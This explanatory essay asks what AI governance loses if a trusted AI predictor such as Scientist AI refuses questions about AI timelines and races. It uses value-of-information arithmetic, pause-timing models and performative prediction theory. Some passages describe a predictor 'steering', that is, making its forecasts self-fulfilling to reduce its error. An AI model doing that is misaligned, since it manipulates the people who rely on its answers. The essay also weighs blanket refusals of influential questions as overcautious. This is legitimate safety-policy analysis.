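# What AI governance loses if a trusted predictor refuses timeline and race questions

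## The predictor, the questions and the case for refusing them

A trusted predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and that rival parties accept as honest and well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events it rates at 70 per cent happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody has built a trusted predictor, but some researchers want to because a machine that only predicts might be highly capable without having goals of its own.

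Governments and AI laboratories would ask such a machine when AI will become dangerous and who is ahead in building it. But the answers depend on what those governments and laboratories do. Unlike a rain forecast, the predictor's answer can therefore change what it describes. A laboratory that learns that its rival is close behind, for example, may cut its safety testing to stay in front. One proposed safeguard is to have the predictor refuse such questions, but the government or laboratory that asked must then decide without the answer.

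### A Predictor and the program around it

The worked-out example of a trusted predictor is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in June 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach goals. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out mathematical definitions, requirements and a safety theorem.

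The core of the design is a component called the Predictor. A user enters a statement about the world, and the Predictor returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. The statement has to be definite enough to be true or false. "Red is the best color" does not qualify, and "laboratory A is ahead in AI" would not either unless it specified a measure and a date. A "when" question has to become a series of dated statements (by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on), whose probabilities form a curve.

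The number should approximate a Bayesian posterior. Roughly, this means starting with a very wide range of causal explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and then shifting weight towards those that best explain a fixed body of data. The answer to a question is the weighted average of what the explanations predict. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the data, the starting weights and the range of explanations, and not on any view about what effects its answers should have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power.

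The data must go through a step the designers call contextualization. When a chief executive tells an interviewer that her company will have human-level AI by 2028, the dataset records only that she said so, where and when. The Predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis and weighs it against the rest of the evidence. This step matters a good deal for questions about AI, because much of the public evidence consists of statements by companies that have a commercial interest in what they say.

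Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result. He can make his forecast correct by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A machine could learn to do the same if its training favoured forecasts that came true after release. Training therefore uses only data already collected, and nothing that an answer later causes feeds back into the same training run. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared the result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

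"Non-agentic" here mostly means having that indifference to outcomes. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on how many actions a system can take, how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They want a highly intelligent system with few available actions and as little preference as possible.

A surrounding program, the Scaffold, puts questions to the Predictor and controls whether users see the answers. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the number is released and if it is withheld. If release raises the risk too far, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates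 a 55 per cent chance that it would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

Abstention, or refusal, therefore happens in the Scaffold. The Predictor produces a number for every query it accepts, and the Scaffold withholds some of those numbers under a rule that someone wrote. Because the rule could have been different, it makes sense to ask what is lost by using it.

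### How far the work has got

As of late 2026 nobody has deployed a system with these properties, and the theory is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Their argument for accuracy holds in the limit of ample data and computation. They prove that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor if dangerous ones are rare among Predictors of similar accuracy and training does not happen to favour them. They add that neither the rarity of dangerous Predictors nor the degree to which training favours them can be computed directly in practice, and they leave testing the main assumptions on real systems to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues identify another gap that bears directly on refusal. To handle forecasts that change events, the system must estimate what would happen if it gave each possible answer, and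 ensuring that these estimates are accurate "remains an open problem".

In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, and in September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that watches another company's AI system, estimates the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Advising governments on when dangerous AI might arrive is a much harder job, and it is not among the three primary uses that Bengio and colleagues listed in 2025 (a tool for scientists, a guardrail, and an aid to building smarter AI safely). A version on the scale of the leading commercial models would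 cost billions, according to the account accompanying Wiblin's interview, and critics he mentions there think it may come too late to matter.

For a finished Predictor to be trusted, rivals would also have to accept it, and no theorem can guarantee that. Bengio and colleagues set aside the possibility that someone engineers the data or the starting weights so that an honest calculation steers events towards harm. A suspicious rival would probably check for this first. Bengio is also campaigning for a slowdown in AI development, as CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A laboratory that receives a forecast plainly implying it should slow down may well ask who built the Predictor, though Bengio's campaigning is not evidence of bias in the design.

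For now, any claim about how a trusted machine predictor would affect AI policy has to be inferred from mathematical models and the long record of human forecasters.

### The questions and the decisions

A timeline question is about when AI will reach a stated capability. One example is how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system can do all the work of an AI research team without human direction. Another is how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, some model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

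A race question is about who is ahead in AI development, by how much, or how rivals will act. For example, what is the probability that laboratory A will have the automated research team at least six months before laboratory B? What is the probability that laboratory B will keep to a pause it has promised? For a public version of Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring questions about the behaviour of agents, because a user could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to synthesise a drug. Read literally, that rule would also bar questions about what a rival laboratory will do, including the second example above, although its purpose is unrelated to races.

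Three decisions depend on such answers. A legislature may set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation (measured in operations, or FLOP) above which legal duties apply to a model. To set it well, the legislature needs some idea of how much computation the first dangerous models will take and how soon developers will be able to build equally dangerous ones with less.

A government or laboratory may also have to choose when to pause development, a choice that depends almost entirely on a timeline question. If it pauses long before the danger, it gives up useful systems and perhaps the political support for a second pause. If it waits too long, the pause comes after the event it was meant to guard against.

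The last decision is whether rival laboratories slow down together. Each might be willing if the others were, but it has to judge how far ahead or behind it is and whether the others will keep their word. These are race questions, and the laboratories have the most reason to mislead each other about them.

### Three reasons for refusing

The writings on Scientist AI contain three separate reasons for withholding an answer. They are easy to confuse because the user sees the same "noprediction" in every case.

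A predictor can express uncertainty about the world in the probability it gives, so the argument that it is too uncertain to answer justifies fewer refusals than it seems to. No one can know today whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day in 2030, but 5 per cent is a perfectly good answer, as 40 per cent would be to a question about automated research in 2028. The predictor has a better reason to refuse when the probability itself is in doubt, because it had too little computing power to come near the right posterior or may have misread the statement. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins or abstention. More data or computation can fix these problems, which removes the reason to refuse.

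Another reason to refuse is that the answer would cause harm through what the user does with it, as with the toxin. The predictor may be quite sure of its answer, and giving it doesn't affect whether the statement is true, since the chemistry works or fails whatever anyone says about it.

The remaining reason to refuse is that the answer would heavily influence the outcome. Researchers call a prediction performative when announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. The standard example is an election, where a forecast from a universally trusted source could decide the vote. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed that a guardrail withhold any prediction that would influence the world in ways that go against ethical guidelines, and they gave elections as an example. They also suggested having the system predict as though it did not exist or had no effect on anything. That would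 remove a motive for hidden steering, but it would not stop readers from reacting to the prediction. More data would not help either, because a better forecaster is more widely believed and so probably has more influence.

The cases can overlap. A race forecast might do harm through its influence if it drives the laboratory in second place to take risks. But influence alone does not trigger refusal in the 2026 version of the design. The Scaffold looks for a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it, and withholds that number only if releasing it adds too much to the risk of a harm the designers have specified. The designers could add "a faster race" to those harms. Refusing all timeline and race questions because the answers are influential would be a broader policy than the one Bengio and colleagues have formalised, and it needs its own defence.

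Defenders of refusal argue that it keeps the predictor from steering the world it describes. Suppose that two laboratories will race if each hears that the other will race, and will hold back if each hears that the other will hold back. Either forecast would come true once released, so the predictor cannot choose between them on accuracy, and whoever wrote the Scaffold's tie-breaking rule ends up deciding how the two companies behave. Bengio and colleagues allow such choices if the criteria are explicit and audited, for instance a preference for the answer with the lower predicted harm. A defender of refusal can reply that such a rule is still a policy, however well audited, and that rivals who notice it in their forecasts will stop trusting them. On this view, the predictor should refuse so that the choice stays with people who can be held to account.

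But refusal removes the predictor's answers where they matter most. Forecasts influence events largely because people with power act on them, and those people usually ask because they want to act well. A rule against influential answers would let the predictor answer questions about the weather in Montreal but not about the date by which a pause has to begin. Askers who are refused will still want to know, and may turn to the laboratories, which have an interest in the answer, or to forecasters whom the askers' rivals do not believe. The formal case for refusal is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues measure the risk of releasing an answer against the risk of withholding it, and they assume that withholding is the conservative option because nothing follows from it. They write that where abstention itself carries risk, the right threshold "requires separate analysis". AI policy looks very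 much like such a case, because a legislature that gets no answer must still write some number into the law or leave the law unwritten, while training runs continue.

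## Why an answer is worth most where it has most influence

When a predictor refuses to answer, the government or laboratory that asked loses the difference between how well it would have chosen with the answer and how well it chooses without it. Decision analysts call this difference the value of information and have studied it since around 1960. By their calculation, an answer that changes nobody's decision has no value, however accurate it is. This is a problem for anyone who wants the predictor to withhold influential answers, because those are the only answers that have value by this measure.

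### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the fall in expected loss when someone decides with an answer instead of without it. (Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.) Without an answer, the expected loss is that of the best choice on present beliefs. With one, it is the average of the expected losses from the best choice after each answer the predictor might give, weighted by how likely each answer is. For a lone decision-maker who knows how reliable the predictor is, the expected loss can never be higher with an answer than without one, since she can always ignore the answer.

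*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces two measures of the value of information, one to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who in 1961 used the increase in expected utility, and the other to Ronald Howard, who in 1967 used the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the information. The two measures are guaranteed to rank pieces of information the same way across different decisions only if the decision-maker is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average loss. A government should therefore settle its attitude to risk before comparing how much refusal harms its decision on a compute threshold with how much it harms its decision on a pause. The calculations below assume risk neutrality.

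A classic bidding problem from the 1960s shows what makes information valuable. A company is bidding for a contract. It thinks its own cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that. Learning the rival's bid would add about $281,000, or 27 times as much, although the company's uncertainty about the rival is only twice as wide. The company can do more with the rival's bid, because it can either undercut it by a dollar or stay out. Answers to race questions would provide this second kind of information, about what a rival will do.

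### A pause with and without the answer

Suppose a government must decide whether to pause AI development now. It thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the timeline is short, meaning that dangerous AI will arrive within two years if development continues at its present pace. The "if" matters, because it stops the pause itself from changing whether the timeline counts as short, and so keeps self-fulfilling answers out of the example. The losses, in arbitrary units, are invented:

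| | Short timeline (chance 0.3) | Long timeline (chance 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 20 | 40 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 |

Continuing AI development when the timeline is short is the disastrous case. A pause that comes in time still does some harm, and a needless one does more, partly because it may make people less willing to pause again when it would help, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

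Without an answer, pausing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34 and continuing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the government continues. With a perfect answer, it would pause only if the timeline were short, and its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 = 6. The perfect answer is therefore worth 30 − 6 = 24.

Now take a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the timeline is short or long. There are four cases:

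- The timeline is short and the predictor announces "short" (probability 0.27). The government pauses and loses 20.
- The timeline is long and the predictor announces "short" (0.07). The government pauses needlessly and loses 40.
- The timeline is short and the predictor announces "long" (0.03). The government continues and loses 100.
- The timeline is long and the predictor announces "long" (0.63). The government continues and loses nothing.

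The expected loss is 5.4 + 2.8 + 3 + 0 = 11.2, so the answer is worth 30 − 11.2 = 18.8. All of that gain comes from the announcement "short", because when the government hears "long" it does what it would have done anyway.

A real trusted predictor would answer with probabilities. In this example, it would put the chance of a short timeline at 79 per cent (0.27 out of 0.34) instead of saying "short", and at about 5 per cent instead of saying "long". Good calibration alone would not make it useful, because a predictor that answered "30 per cent" every time could be perfectly calibrated and still give this government no new information.

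### When the answer is worth nothing

The government should pause once it puts the chance of a short timeline above one third. Its 30 per cent lies just below that, which is why it has so much to gain from asking. With other starting beliefs, and the same 90 per cent predictor, the results are:

| Chance of a short timeline before asking | Choice without an answer | Expected loss without an answer | Expected loss with an answer | Value of the answer |
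|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Continue | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | Continue | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 30% | Continue | 30 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| 33.3% | Either | 33.3 | 12 | 21.3 |
| 50% | Pause | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| 70% | Pause | 26 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| 90% | Pause | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The answer has no value to a government that puts the chance of a short timeline below about 5 per cent or above about 82 per cent. A government that starts at 4 per cent and is told "short" moves only to 27 per cent, which is not enough to make it pause. One that starts at 90 per cent and is told "long" still thinks a short timeline likely enough to pause. A government that starts between one third and 82 per cent would pause by default, so the useful answer is "long", which avoids a needless pause.

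Higher stakes don't necessarily make the answer more valuable. Suppose the loss from continuing into a short timeline were 1,000 instead of 100. A government that put the chance of a short timeline at 30 per cent would now pause without asking, at an expected loss of 34. If the predictor said "long", the remaining 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 would still outweigh the loss from pausing, so the government would pause anyway. The 90 per cent predictor would therefore be worth nothing to it, although a perfect one would be worth 28. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a view like this. They regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence and, as Bostrom notes, propose a treaty of unlimited duration against it. A forecast of the date might affect how quickly they try to get the treaty signed, but it would hardly change the terms they want.

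An answer could probably move policymakers without such fixed views, because published forecasts disagree so much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) in the 2030s. A large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for a similar milestone, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey held one year before. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. A minister who gives each of these sources some weight will end up with a probability some distance from both 0 and 100 per cent.

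### The case against refusing influential answers

An answer is valuable only through the decisions it changes. So a rule that withholds answers because they would have a lot of influence tends to withhold the most valuable ones, while allowing answers that are harmless because nobody would act on them.

In the pause example, changing from "continue" to "pause" saves the government at most 80 (100 − 20), so the value of asking cannot exceed 80 times the chance that the answer changes its decision. With the 90 per cent predictor, that chance is 0.34, so asking could be worth at most about 27, and the government actually gains 18.8. If a rule allowed the predictor to answer only when its answer had less than a 5 per cent chance of changing the government's decision, asking would always be worth less than 4.

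The nearest published statement of this argument is in a paper on the theory of prediction machines, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026). Heitzig writes that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to move them, so its influence on the world is "the point rather than a bug". His example is a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed. He is concerned about the machine choosing among answers that would each come true, and his remedy removes that choice but leaves the influence. The argument for AI governance given here is a reconstruction that combines Heitzig's observation with the older theory of the value of information and applies both to timeline and race questions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also holds that AI-generated forecasts can improve governance if leaders at all levels have them, but it expresses a hope about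 the same mechanism and does not test it.

The argument is much stronger against a blanket refusal than against the Scaffold's own rule, which weighs the risk of releasing a number against the risk of withholding it. The result of that rule depends a good deal on who writes the list of harms. Suppose the designers listed "development continues into a short timeline" as a harm. In the pause example, its probability is 30 per cent if the Scaffold withholds the answer and 3 per cent if it releases it, so the rule would favour release. If the list contained only harms from publication, such as a faster race, the same rule would favour refusal, because it would count no harm from withholding the answer.

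### Adding the cost of the announcement

The example so far has a single reader, but real announcements have many, and some of them may react in ways that hurt everyone. A rival laboratory may cut its safety testing, or investors may put in money that speeds up development. Call the extra loss from such reactions the distortion, *d*, and suppose that it occurs whenever the predictor announces "short". It is separate from whatever the government gains by choosing better.

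The predictor announces "short" with probability 0.34, so the expected loss with answers becomes 11.2 + 0.34*d*. Refusing leaves the loss at 30, so answering is better when *d* is below 18.8 / 0.34, or about 55.

That much distortion would be worse than a needless pause (40) and more than half as bad as the disaster itself (100). If it consisted of a higher chance of another disaster of the same size, one announcement would have to raise that chance by 55 percentage points before refusal became the better policy.

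But the margin depends on the government's starting beliefs. It shrinks to 20 if the government begins at 10 per cent, to 28 at 50 per cent, and to about 8 at 70 per cent. At 70 per cent the government would pause anyway, so an announcement of "short" does not change its decision but still provokes everyone else.

Two of the assumptions also favour answering. The first is that only "short" does damage. "Long" might do some too, for instance by making laboratories careless about safety, and if both answers did equal damage, the break-even would fall to 18.8. The second is that a government which gets no answer has no other source of forecasts. If it can turn to human forecasters who are right 75 per cent of the time and whose forecasts cause no distortion, its expected loss without an answer is 19 instead of 30. Refusal then adds only 7.8 to its expected loss, and the break-even distortion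 drops to about 23. (If the 30 per cent already reflects those forecasters' views, the original figure stands.) Nobody knows whether human forecasters are that accurate on this subject, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

To hide a "short" forecast, a predictor has to refuse the timeline question whatever its forecast is, even when an answer would do no harm. If it refused only when the forecast was "short", readers who knew the rule would take silence to mean "short" and react in much the same way as they would to the answer itself.

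### Influence that is not worth having

The argument above shows only that an answer has no value unless it influences a decision. An answer that does influence one could still have little or no value.

One forecast raises the government's estimated probability of a short timeline from 30 to 34 per cent, and another raises it from 30 to 90 per cent. Both lead the government to pause instead of continuing. At 34 per cent, continuing has an expected loss of 34 and pausing 33.2, so pausing reduces the expected loss by 0.8. At 90 per cent, the expected losses are 90 and 22, a reduction of 68. A rule that measured influence by changes in behaviour would treat the two forecasts alike, although the second is worth 85 times as much as the first.

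Influence can also come from misplaced trust. Suppose the predictor is no better than a coin toss but the government believes it is right 90 per cent of the time. The government will pause on half of all occasions, and its expected loss will rise from 30 to 32. The harm is small because continuing was only slightly better than pausing. In this example, always obeying a predictor reduces the expected loss if the predictor is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. Obeying a poor predictor does far more harm when the default choice is much better than the alternative.

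A larger difficulty is that an answer may benefit the asker without benefiting anyone else. In the bidding problem, the company that learns its rival's bid takes contracts that the rival would have won. A laboratory that asks how far its competitor is behind may want to know how much safety testing it can skip. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, actors who care only about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk in deploying AGI than humanity as a whole should. An answer that helps such an actor make its best choice is valuable on the actor's own table of losses but may be harmful on everybody else's. The 18.8 in the pause example counts in favour of answering only if the government's losses fairly represent the public's.

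An answer therefore has two kinds of influence. All of its value comes from its effect on the decision of the person who asked, while most of the distortion comes from its effect on rivals, investors and anyone else who reads it. A rule that measures the answer's total effect on the world adds the two together, when it should weigh the value of one against the distortion from the other.

A forecast that nobody expected would greatly change every reader's beliefs, so the news that would influence a government most will often influence its rivals and investors most as well. The effects on these groups are therefore hard to separate in practice. A ban on influential answers removes many of the most valuable answers along with many of the most damaging ones, and decision theory provides no general way to tell whether the benefit outweighs the loss.

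An asker who has no power to act, or has already decided, gains nothing from an answer, but the world still bears the distortion, so refusal is right even if the distortion is small. Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have often underused forecasts, partly because they can learn little from a bare probability about whether any particular action would change it. The case for answering is strongest when the asker is undecided, can act in time, and bears losses much like the public's. A legislature drafting a compute threshold comes closer to meeting these conditions than a laboratory planning its next training run.

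### What models of pausing need to know

The pause example is simplified, but researchers have built more detailed models of when to pause, and these show which forecasts a decision-maker would use.

Bostrom's simplest timing model takes the standpoint of people now alive and counts their expected years of life. Launching superintelligence either kills everyone or cuts the annual death rate from 1 in 40 (*m*₀) to 1 in 1,400 (*m*₁). The risk of the bad outcome falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

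(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety research removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is just under 10 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes a little over seven years to fall that far. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once.

This formula includes no timeline forecast because it assumes that superintelligence could be launched at any time. Binder's earlier model also weighs accumulating background danger against the one-off risk of launching. Someone who relied on such models would ask a trusted predictor to estimate the risk and how fast safety research is progressing, and would have little use for a timeline forecast.

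Bostrom's more elaborate model does include a date. He supposes that AGI becomes technically possible after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years and asks how long its owners should then wait before deploying it. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing, and slows as they use up the easy problems. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. This pause begins when AGI-capable systems exist, so people could time it by observation instead of forecasting, if they recognise the moment and can stop at short notice. The date matters more if they can also choose how fast to develop AGI. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is then to reach AGI sooner than the default and keep some time for a pause at the end.

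One version of the model also examines how information changes the launch decision. The owners do not know how dangerous their system is, and initially treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. They occasionally run a safety test, which a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails 20 per cent of the time. Their best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Testing raises expected utility, though only slightly when the tests are this infrequent and crude. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

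His values are controversial. He leaves out future generations and does not claim that this is the right standpoint overall. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on its numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has "close to zero relevance for policy". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Counting future generations would in effect raise the loss from a disaster. This can make an imperfect timeline forecast worth less, because the case for pausing may already be decisive without it, as in the version of the pause example with a loss of 1,000.

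Forecasts play a larger part in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a regulator that promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than the time a rival would need to catch up. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and uses two forecasts from the AI Futures Project. The first, which answers a timeline question, is that development at full speed would take about 18 months from that point to produce AI that outclasses top human experts at virtually everything. The second, which answers a race question, is that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Together, these forecasts give the regulator at most 30 months.

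In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes at least 17.2 months if the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety and research is as productive as the scenario assumes. Both promises can hold only if research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed (17.2 months out of the 30 available). The answer to the race question changes this minimum considerably. If the rival needed only 6 months, the regulator would have 24 months and the minimum would rise to 72 per cent. If the rival were two years behind, it would fall to 41 per cent. These minimums are necessary conditions, and they ignore the computing power that development needs.

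Yet a predictor that refused every timeline and race question could still help a regulator with the unknown that Gan treats as decisive, which is how much protection a month of safety research provides. Better evidence about this would be valuable. A policy that can keep both promises even if research turns out to be much less productive than assumed costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The cheapest policy of the same type would cost 4.1 per cent if the regulator knew that the assumed productivity was right. As Gan makes clear, the scenario's numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements.

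Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers could rely less on forecasts by preparing for a range of timelines and setting triggers for action in advance. A trigger might be AI carrying out software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Some policies, such as steady investment in innovation, would not depend on timelines. A government with good triggers loses less if the predictor refuses, because it can wait until a trigger is met before acting.

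How well this works depends on how long the response takes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that regulators who wait for sufficient evidence may get it only after intervention has become more costly or less effective, and that delay can be orders of magnitude more expensive than acting early. In Gan's scenario, if the trigger is the automation of software engineering, the regulator has 30 months, and safety research needs at least 17 of them, leaving at most 13 to spare. A legislature that took a year after the trigger to pass a law would use up nearly all of that spare time. A forecast of the trigger a year ahead would be very useful to that legislature, but of little use to a regulator that could halt a training run within a week.

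## How an answer, or a refusal, changes what is predicted

The pause example treated the length of the timeline as a fact that no announcement could change, but race questions seldom have such fixed answers. If a trusted predictor announces that a rival laboratory will probably field a certain system within two years, investors may send the rival more money, or another government may cut off its supply of chips. Either response changes how likely the prediction is to come true. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a public forecast can be correct when it affects the outcome it predicts.

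### The dispute over public forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he believed that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, necessarily making the forecast invalid. He thought this problem affected all predictions about society, but not those about nature.

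Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* by distinguishing private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction would come true even though it had changed the course of events. Herbert Simon, also replying in 1954, asked the same about election forecasts, since voters may move toward either the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

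Both replies depend on a reaction function, which gives the probability of an event after someone announces an answer about it. An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, for example if the predictor announces 40 per cent and the chance of the event is then 40 per cent. The 1954 papers proved that at least one such answer exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the probability jump.

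For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a square graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve showing how the resulting probability depends on the announced one starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point. For several predictions at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

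So Morgenstern was wrong to think that influence always makes a forecast false. But the proof does not show how to find a correct forecast, whether there is only one, or whether announcing it helps.

### Three ways of reacting

Suppose the predictor announces a probability *p* that a rival will field the system within two years. If investors prefer projects that look likely to succeed, the announcement could itself change the chance, say to 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Announcing 10 per cent would then make the chance 25 per cent, and announcing 90 per cent would make it 65 per cent. Only an announcement of 40 per cent would match the chance it produces, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

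This is a case of the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), where the chance of the event moves some fraction of the way from an underlying probability towards the forecast. Here the fraction is a half and the underlying probability is 40 per cent. As long as the fraction is below 1, the self-consistent answer is the underlying probability. An announcement therefore changes the chance of the event only if it is wrong.

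That is not always true. The same paper has a "reversion" model, in which a near-certain forecast pulls the outcome back towards even odds, for instance because supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If a candidate would have a 90 per cent chance without this effect, the self-consistent forecast is about 78 per cent. A laboratory told that it was almost certain to win a race might similarly relax.

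Now suppose that announcing a higher probability makes the event less likely. A government that hears its rival is close restricts the rival's supply of chips, and the chance of the event becomes 0.7 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the announced probability. If the predictor announces 70 per cent, the chance falls to 35 per cent and the forecast looks alarmist. If it announces 20 per cent, the government does little and the chance is 60 per cent. The forecast matches the resulting chance only if the predictor announces 0.7 / 1.5, or about 47 per cent.

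The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasts of disaster often make the disaster less likely, and that some cannot be accurate because the outcome changes in response to any forecast. A reader replied that an accurate number does exist if the reaction is continuous, as the 1954 theorem implies. But the post also raises a problem that the theorem does not address. Climate scientists worry that if their forecasts allow for society's response, they will weaken the concern that drives it. In the example above, the honest answer of 47 per cent leaves a 47 per cent chance of the event, whereas a false announcement of 100 per cent would reduce it to 20 per cent. A predictor that exaggerated would presumably soon lose its readers' trust, but if the event is dangerous, the self-consistent answer does not always have the best consequences.

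In the third case, the reaction to the forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the rival's backers will pay for the final training run only if the predictor puts the chance of success at 50 per cent or more. A forecast below 50 per cent then leads to a 20 per cent chance of success, and a higher or equal forecast leads to an 80 per cent chance. Forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent are therefore both self-consistent. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one, as with the two laboratories that would race or hold back according to the forecast, yet the choice largely determines whether the rival fields the system.

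### Choosing between correct answers

If the predictor were rewarded for accuracy after release, training would favour some self-consistent answers over others. The expected squared error of a self-consistent answer *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 per cent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 per cent. Answers of 20 and 80 per cent both have an expected error of 0.16. But if the lower answer were 5 per cent instead of 20, its error would be 0.0475, and the predictor would score better by announcing 5 per cent, which would hold the rival back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, because the predictor reduces its error by changing the world so that it is easier to predict.

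*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes training procedures that avoid this. They hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the prediction to match it, then repeat with the new outcome. The resulting predictions are honest, and the system has no preference among the self-consistent answers, but which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting prediction. In the example with the jump, starting at 30 per cent leads to 20 and starting at 60 per cent leads to 80. An answer determined by accident may be safer than one determined by a hidden goal, but neither laboratory would be happy to have the race settled by accident.

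### When no answer is correct

If the jump goes the other way, no announcement is correct. Suppose the government restricts the rival's chips only after an announcement of 50 per cent or more, and the chance of the event is 20 per cent with the restrictions and 80 per cent without them. The 1954 theorem does not apply because the reaction is not continuous.

Critics have long suspected that real societies often react to predictions in jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 proofs have survived several attacks on their mathematics, but that some authors, such as Henshel in 1995, think continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well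 behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

The objection about jumps is probably stronger for AI races than for elections. When a million voters each have their own threshold for changing their minds, the vote total changes smoothly. Advanced AI depends on a few laboratories and governments, and a single decision by one of them could greatly change the outcome.

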